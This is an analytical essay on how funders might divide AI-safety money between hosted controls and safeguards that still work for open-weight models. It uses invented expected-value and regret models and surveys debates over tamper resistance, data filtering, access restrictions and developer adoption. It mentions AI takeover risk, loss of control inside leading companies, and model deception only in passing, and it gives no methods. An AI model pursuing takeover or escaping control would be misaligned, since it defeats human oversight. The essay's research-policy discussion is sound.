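Suppose a funder has one budget to divide between hosted controls and durable work. If the frontier stays closed, spending everything on hosted controls is worth 10. If the frontier opens, it is worth 1. Spending everything on durable work is worth 6 either way. These values are invented, and *p* is the chance that the frontier opens. The expected values are:

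hosted controls: 10(1 − p) + 1p = 10 − 9p

durable work: 6

If returns are proportional to spending, the last dollar does as much good as the first, so the whole budget should go to whichever option has the higher value. The two are equal when:

10 − 9p = 6, so p = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

The funder buys only hosted controls if *p* is below that point and only durable work if it is above. This rule is a poor guide to a real budget because a small change in the funder's estimate of *p* could move all the money from one to the other.

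Research usually has diminishing returns. A company's first decent filter stops more attacks than its tenth improvement to that filter. One way to represent this is to let each benefit grow with the square root of spending, so that four times the money buys twice the benefit. If *x* is the share that goes to durable work, the total is:

value = (10 − 9p)√(1 − x) + 6√x

At the best split, moving a dollar in either direction gains nothing, so the two options must have equal slopes:

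(10 − 9p) / (2√(1 − x)) = 6 / (2√x)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives:

x = 36 / (36 + (10 − 9p)²)

Durable work then gets about 30% of the budget at p = 0.1, 54% at p = 0.5 and 91% at p = 0.9. A funder who is 90% sure that the frontier will stay closed should still spend almost a third of the budget on work that doesn't depend on that.

The answer changes with the invented values, in some cases a lot.

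| Assumption | Proportional model switches at | Durable share at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | p = 0.44 | 30% | 54% | 91% |
| Durable work is worth 3 instead of 6 | p = 0.78 | 10% | 23% | 71% |
| Hosted controls are worth 4 instead of 1 if the frontier opens | p = 0.67 | 29% | 42% | 63% |

Someone who is pessimistic about tamper resistance might choose the second row. The third row suits someone who expects open models to stay a few months behind closed ones, because hosted controls would still cover the newest capabilities during those months.

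### What the chance of openness might be

Özcan and colleagues expected in July 2025 that increasingly capable open models would keep appearing, and such models have. According to Tech Policy Press, observers have predicted since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that China's government would force its developers to close their models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness and control, which leaves the government free to allow open models or restrict them.

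The online essay *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* says that large companies and governments probably won't want to publish models that can greatly speed up AI research, or that can copy themselves and keep running on their own. DeepSeek's new policy, which makes it harder to release its most dangerous models, is consistent with this prediction.

People also disagree about whether open models are catching up with closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says the gap is narrowing, while *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) says it is probably widening. Both could be right, because danielms includes models that companies use only internally. If so, the public frontier could become more open while the most capable models stay closed, and a thief would gain more by stealing one of those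 closed models.

None of these forecasts includes a probability. A funder might use a range, say from 0.3 to 0.7, and estimate it separately for hacking and biology. Over that range, with the original values and square-root returns, durable work should get between 40% and 72% of the budget, and an even split would achieve at least 97% of the best possible value. A funder who spent everything on hosted controls would lose nearly half the available value at *p* = 0.7. In this model, avoiding extreme allocations matters much more than estimating *p* precisely.

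### Choosing by regret

A funder who distrusts any estimate of *p* can compare regrets instead. A budget's regret is how much less it achieves than the best budget the funder could have chosen knowing the future. With square-root returns, the best possible values are √136 ≈ 11.66 if the frontier stays closed and √37 ≈ 6.08 if it opens.

| Share spent on durable work | Regret if the frontier stays closed | Regret if it opens |
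|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.66 | 5.08 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 1.13 |
| 62% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 5.66 | 0.08 |

The rule of minimising the worst regret picks the share at which the two regrets are equal:

11.66 − 10√(1 − x) − 6√x = 6.08 − √(1 − x) − 6√x

The 6√x terms cancel, leaving √(1 − x) ≈ 0.62 and x ≈ 0.62. A funder maximising expected value would choose the same share at p ≈ 0.58. The rule still splits the budget when returns are proportional to spending. The regrets are then 4x and 5(1 − x), which are equal when durable work gets 5/9 of the budget, or about 56%.

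The rule ignores evidence about *p*. If a funder had good reason to put *p* at 0.1, spending 62% on durable work would be insurance against an unlikely future. The rule also depends on the same invented values as the rest of the model, so it removes only one of the guesses.

### Deciding some of it later

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and a funder will learn whether the frontier has opened after spending half the budget. Committing the whole budget now gives an expected value of 8.14. Spending the first half on hosted controls and choosing the rest later raises this to 8.31, and spending the first half on durable work raises it to 8.70. A mixture of the two does slightly better. Durable work is the better place to start because much of it will be useful whether or not the frontier opens, and the funder can still turn to hosted controls afterwards.

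The order matters more in practice than in this calculation, which is based on the assumption that work funded later is just as good. That is roughly true of a hosted filter but false of data filtering and removable modules, which have to be ready before pretraining.

Developers can't take back a model's weights once they release them, and some researchers want to make that choice less final. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes split deployment, in which users download most of a model while the developer keeps some layers on its own server and could later cut off access to them. This makes the model slower, because the two machines have to exchange data for every token. Attackers can also easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and nobody knows how hard this would be with large ones.

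Another proposal is to publish the model in encrypted form and have users send their inputs to the developer for encryption. Existing systems can handle models with at most tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many. Hardware locking, which ties a model to approved chips, would require specialised equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford. Rosati and colleagues argue that proofs of what can't work are valuable because they help researchers avoid those approaches and focus on ideas like these. Each idea is unlikely to succeed, but if one did, developers could share a model widely and still withdraw it.

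### Money that others will spend anyway

An AI company has its own reasons to pay for hosted controls. Abuse of its service damages its reputation, and a government may order a model offline over a single jailbreak, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. An outside funder should therefore ask what its money would add.

Let *h* be the amount that companies already spend on hosted controls, measured in units of the funder's budget. The best share for durable work becomes:

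x = 36(1 + h) / (36 + (10 − 9p)²), up to a maximum of 100%

If companies already spend as much on hosted controls as the funder's whole budget (h = 1), durable work should get 61% of the funder's money at p = 0.1, up from 30%, and all of it at p = 0.5. Hosted controls are still just as valuable, but they need less philanthropic funding.

Companies have weaker reasons to protect people from models after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls private developers' incentives to build robust safeguards for open models "currently limited". Researchers face a similar problem because even successful safeguards will resist only some attacks, which makes the work risky and the reward modest.

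Published spending figures are too coarse to show how far this has skewed research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing among customers, capability research and safety research. It cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure doesn't separate safety from capability research, or controls that only work on hosted models from safety work that stays useful if weights are open.

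Citations give a rough idea of where researchers have put their effort. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites about two dozen works on methods for tamper-resistant training, but only seven on using pretraining data to prevent unsafe capabilities. These citations aren't a complete count of the research, and the gap may partly reflect cost, since university groups can rarely afford to pretrain models. But the work on pretraining data includes the more encouraging results, so funding more pretraining experiments looks like a reasonable bet.

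### Whether open developers use the work

The allocation model gives durable work its full value in an open future, which assumes that developers adopt it. Let *q* be the chance that they do. If the frontier opens, durable work is then worth 6q instead of 6. With proportional returns, the switching point becomes:

p = 4 / (3 + 6q)

The break-even value of *p* is 4/9 if adoption is certain (*q* = 1), as before, and rises to 2/3 at *q* = 0.5. If *q* is below 1/6, hosted controls are the better choice at every value of *p*. Software fixes and DNA screening don't need a model developer's cooperation, so this objection applies mainly to work on training data and weights.

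Adoption of safeguards for open models has been poor so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests of what the model could do after tampering. Of the image and video generators examined, two had documentation that mentioned choosing data for safety, and none had documentation that mentioned any of the other measures. Developers may have taken measures they didn't document, but nobody else can check or copy those.

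This may be changing. The documentation for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures, but in November 2026 the company co-wrote the framework in which Tse and colleagues call data filtering one of the most durable defences currently available. Its next model reports should show whether it uses the method.

A safeguard's drawbacks probably affect whether developers adopt it more than persuasion does. Data filtering can add less than 1% to training compute, whereas the best-known form of tamper-resistant training made models noticeably less knowledgeable. A commenter on *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* suggests starting with small models, because customers who want broad knowledge choose larger ones. A developer could then remove virology, or even all of biology, from a small model's training data and lose few users.

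François and colleagues report that where regulation is unsettled, developers often adopt safety measures because they fear for their reputation, and that cheaper and simpler tools can also get them to act. Under the European Union's code of practice, a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes responsible for it as a provider. But Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is to blame when somebody modifies an open model to do harm. This makes the law less effective, because a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm has less reason to spend money preventing it.

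Hedlin names GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen as leading open models, and all four come from Chinese companies. If those few companies adopted a method, it could quickly reach much of the open frontier. Western funders therefore have a practical reason to pay for joint work and to publish their methods in full, because a method that one American company keeps secret would do nothing for these models.

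### More releases, and time that nobody uses

Better safeguards may lead developers to publish more. Thinking Machines says openly that each new defence allows it to open models that were "previously too risky to release". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard cuts the expected harm of each release by 40% and developers respond by releasing twice as many models:

2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2

Total harm rises by 20%, but the extra models also bring benefits, so this could still be a good trade. It becomes a bad one if developers overestimate the safeguard, as has happened repeatedly with tamper-resistant training. Funders who pay for building safeguards should therefore also pay people to attack them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith testers from legal action, and even put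 obstacles in their way. Removing those obstacles would cost very little.

Much durable work doesn't prevent harm permanently but delays it, and a delay is useful only if someone prepares during it. Suppose a funder spends a share *a* of the budget on creating delay and the rest on preparation, such as fixing software. If both have proportional returns, the amount of preparation completed in time is proportional to:

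a × (1 − a)

This is highest at a = 0.5 and zero at either end. The exact half depends on a very simple assumption, but funding only one of the two generally achieves little. In Project Glasswing, defenders got months of early access, yet most of the flaws Anthropic reported in open-source software still had no known patch in November.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* makes the related point that if much safety progress comes from thinking and experiments that need little computing power, slowing development gives that progress more time, while extra computing power for safety adds relatively little. Funders who take this view might pay for researchers before computing power.

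### Rival priorities

People often disagree about what to fund because they are most worried about different groups of people. François and colleagues, who include people from Hugging Face, Meta and Google DeepMind, want better tools for people who deploy open models in good faith. Closed models usually come with filters, but a business that downloads an open model has to assemble its own from tools that overlap and often don't work together. The group's priorities include better content filters, shared safety infrastructure and safeguards for AI agents. Their paper grew out of a November 2024 meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held with more than 45 participants.

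In the allocation model, this work would raise the value of hosted controls in an open future, perhaps from 1 to 4. Casper worries more about criminals, who would omit such tools. He points out that today's safety frameworks developed in response to closed models, and wants researchers to work more on training data, tamper resistance and realistic attacks.

A second camp wants to keep the most dangerous models closed. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the public dispute between Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) groups OpenAI with Anthropic and places Meta and Hugging Face with NVIDIA, though OpenAI has also released the open-weight gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues' tiered scheme lies between the two positions.

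For this camp, research on how to restrict access is as important as research on safeguards. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Successful restrictions would lower *p*, which the allocation model treats as fixed. However, the model shouldn't count as evidence for restrictions, because it gives hosted controls a high value in a closed future and openness no value of its own, so a closed future looks better by construction.

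Defenders of openness would object to that omission. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls new policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. *Media Monitor* reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent an extreme concentration of power. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US government concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended preparing to monitor open models and act if they became more capable. They have since become much more capable, and GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits is the clearest example. The government's conclusion therefore needs revisiting, though it may still hold.

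Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority so that it doesn't cede open-model development to China. This would give schools and hospitals a better choice, but it would do less about criminals, who can pick whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

The argument for prioritising resilience is that defences outside the model work whether it is open, closed or stolen. Tse and colleagues say that open release shifts the burden of reducing risk back to pretraining and outwards to the rest of society. Thinking Machines plans grants for outside researchers to strengthen those societal defences. Tse and colleagues add that giving defenders access to models lowers overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than open models become more capable and reach attackers. Resilience also offers little protection so far against mass persuasion.

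According to danielms, the most urgent danger comes from AI systems that help to build more powerful successors inside the leading companies, and governments should stop frontier development. The author argues that current open models aren't capable enough to start that process and that smaller developers lack the computing power. The author works for a company that serves open models and so has an interest in directing attention away from them. If the argument is right, though, the most pressing work is on loss of control inside the leading companies, and public release matters less.

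Another dispute concerns how much safety research needs open models at the frontier. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. The author still thinks that releasing them would probably do more good than harm, mostly because outside research and public awareness would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which the essay puts at roughly 30%. The author doesn't campaign for such releases, and thinks they would become harmful at higher levels of capability.

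The estimate of deaths is fragile. It starts from Covid-19, which killed about 30 million people by the essay's count, and assumes that the yearly chance of such a pandemic rises by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33 points, or deadlier pandemics. The benefit to research is even harder to quantify. One commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest models, and thought they mostly used versions with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The author replied that people also use 70-billion-parameter models and would probably move to larger ones.

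*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the underlying disagreement. On one view, researchers need frontier models to study new phenomena such as deception. On the other, important discoveries often come from open models years behind the frontier, after long and unpredictable delays. Data filtering and removable modules fit the second view because researchers developed both on small models.

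*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* concedes that the benefits of open release would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access. Funding secure ways to provide that access would therefore be useful to both supporters and opponents of open release, and the resulting research could help with open models as well as closed ones.
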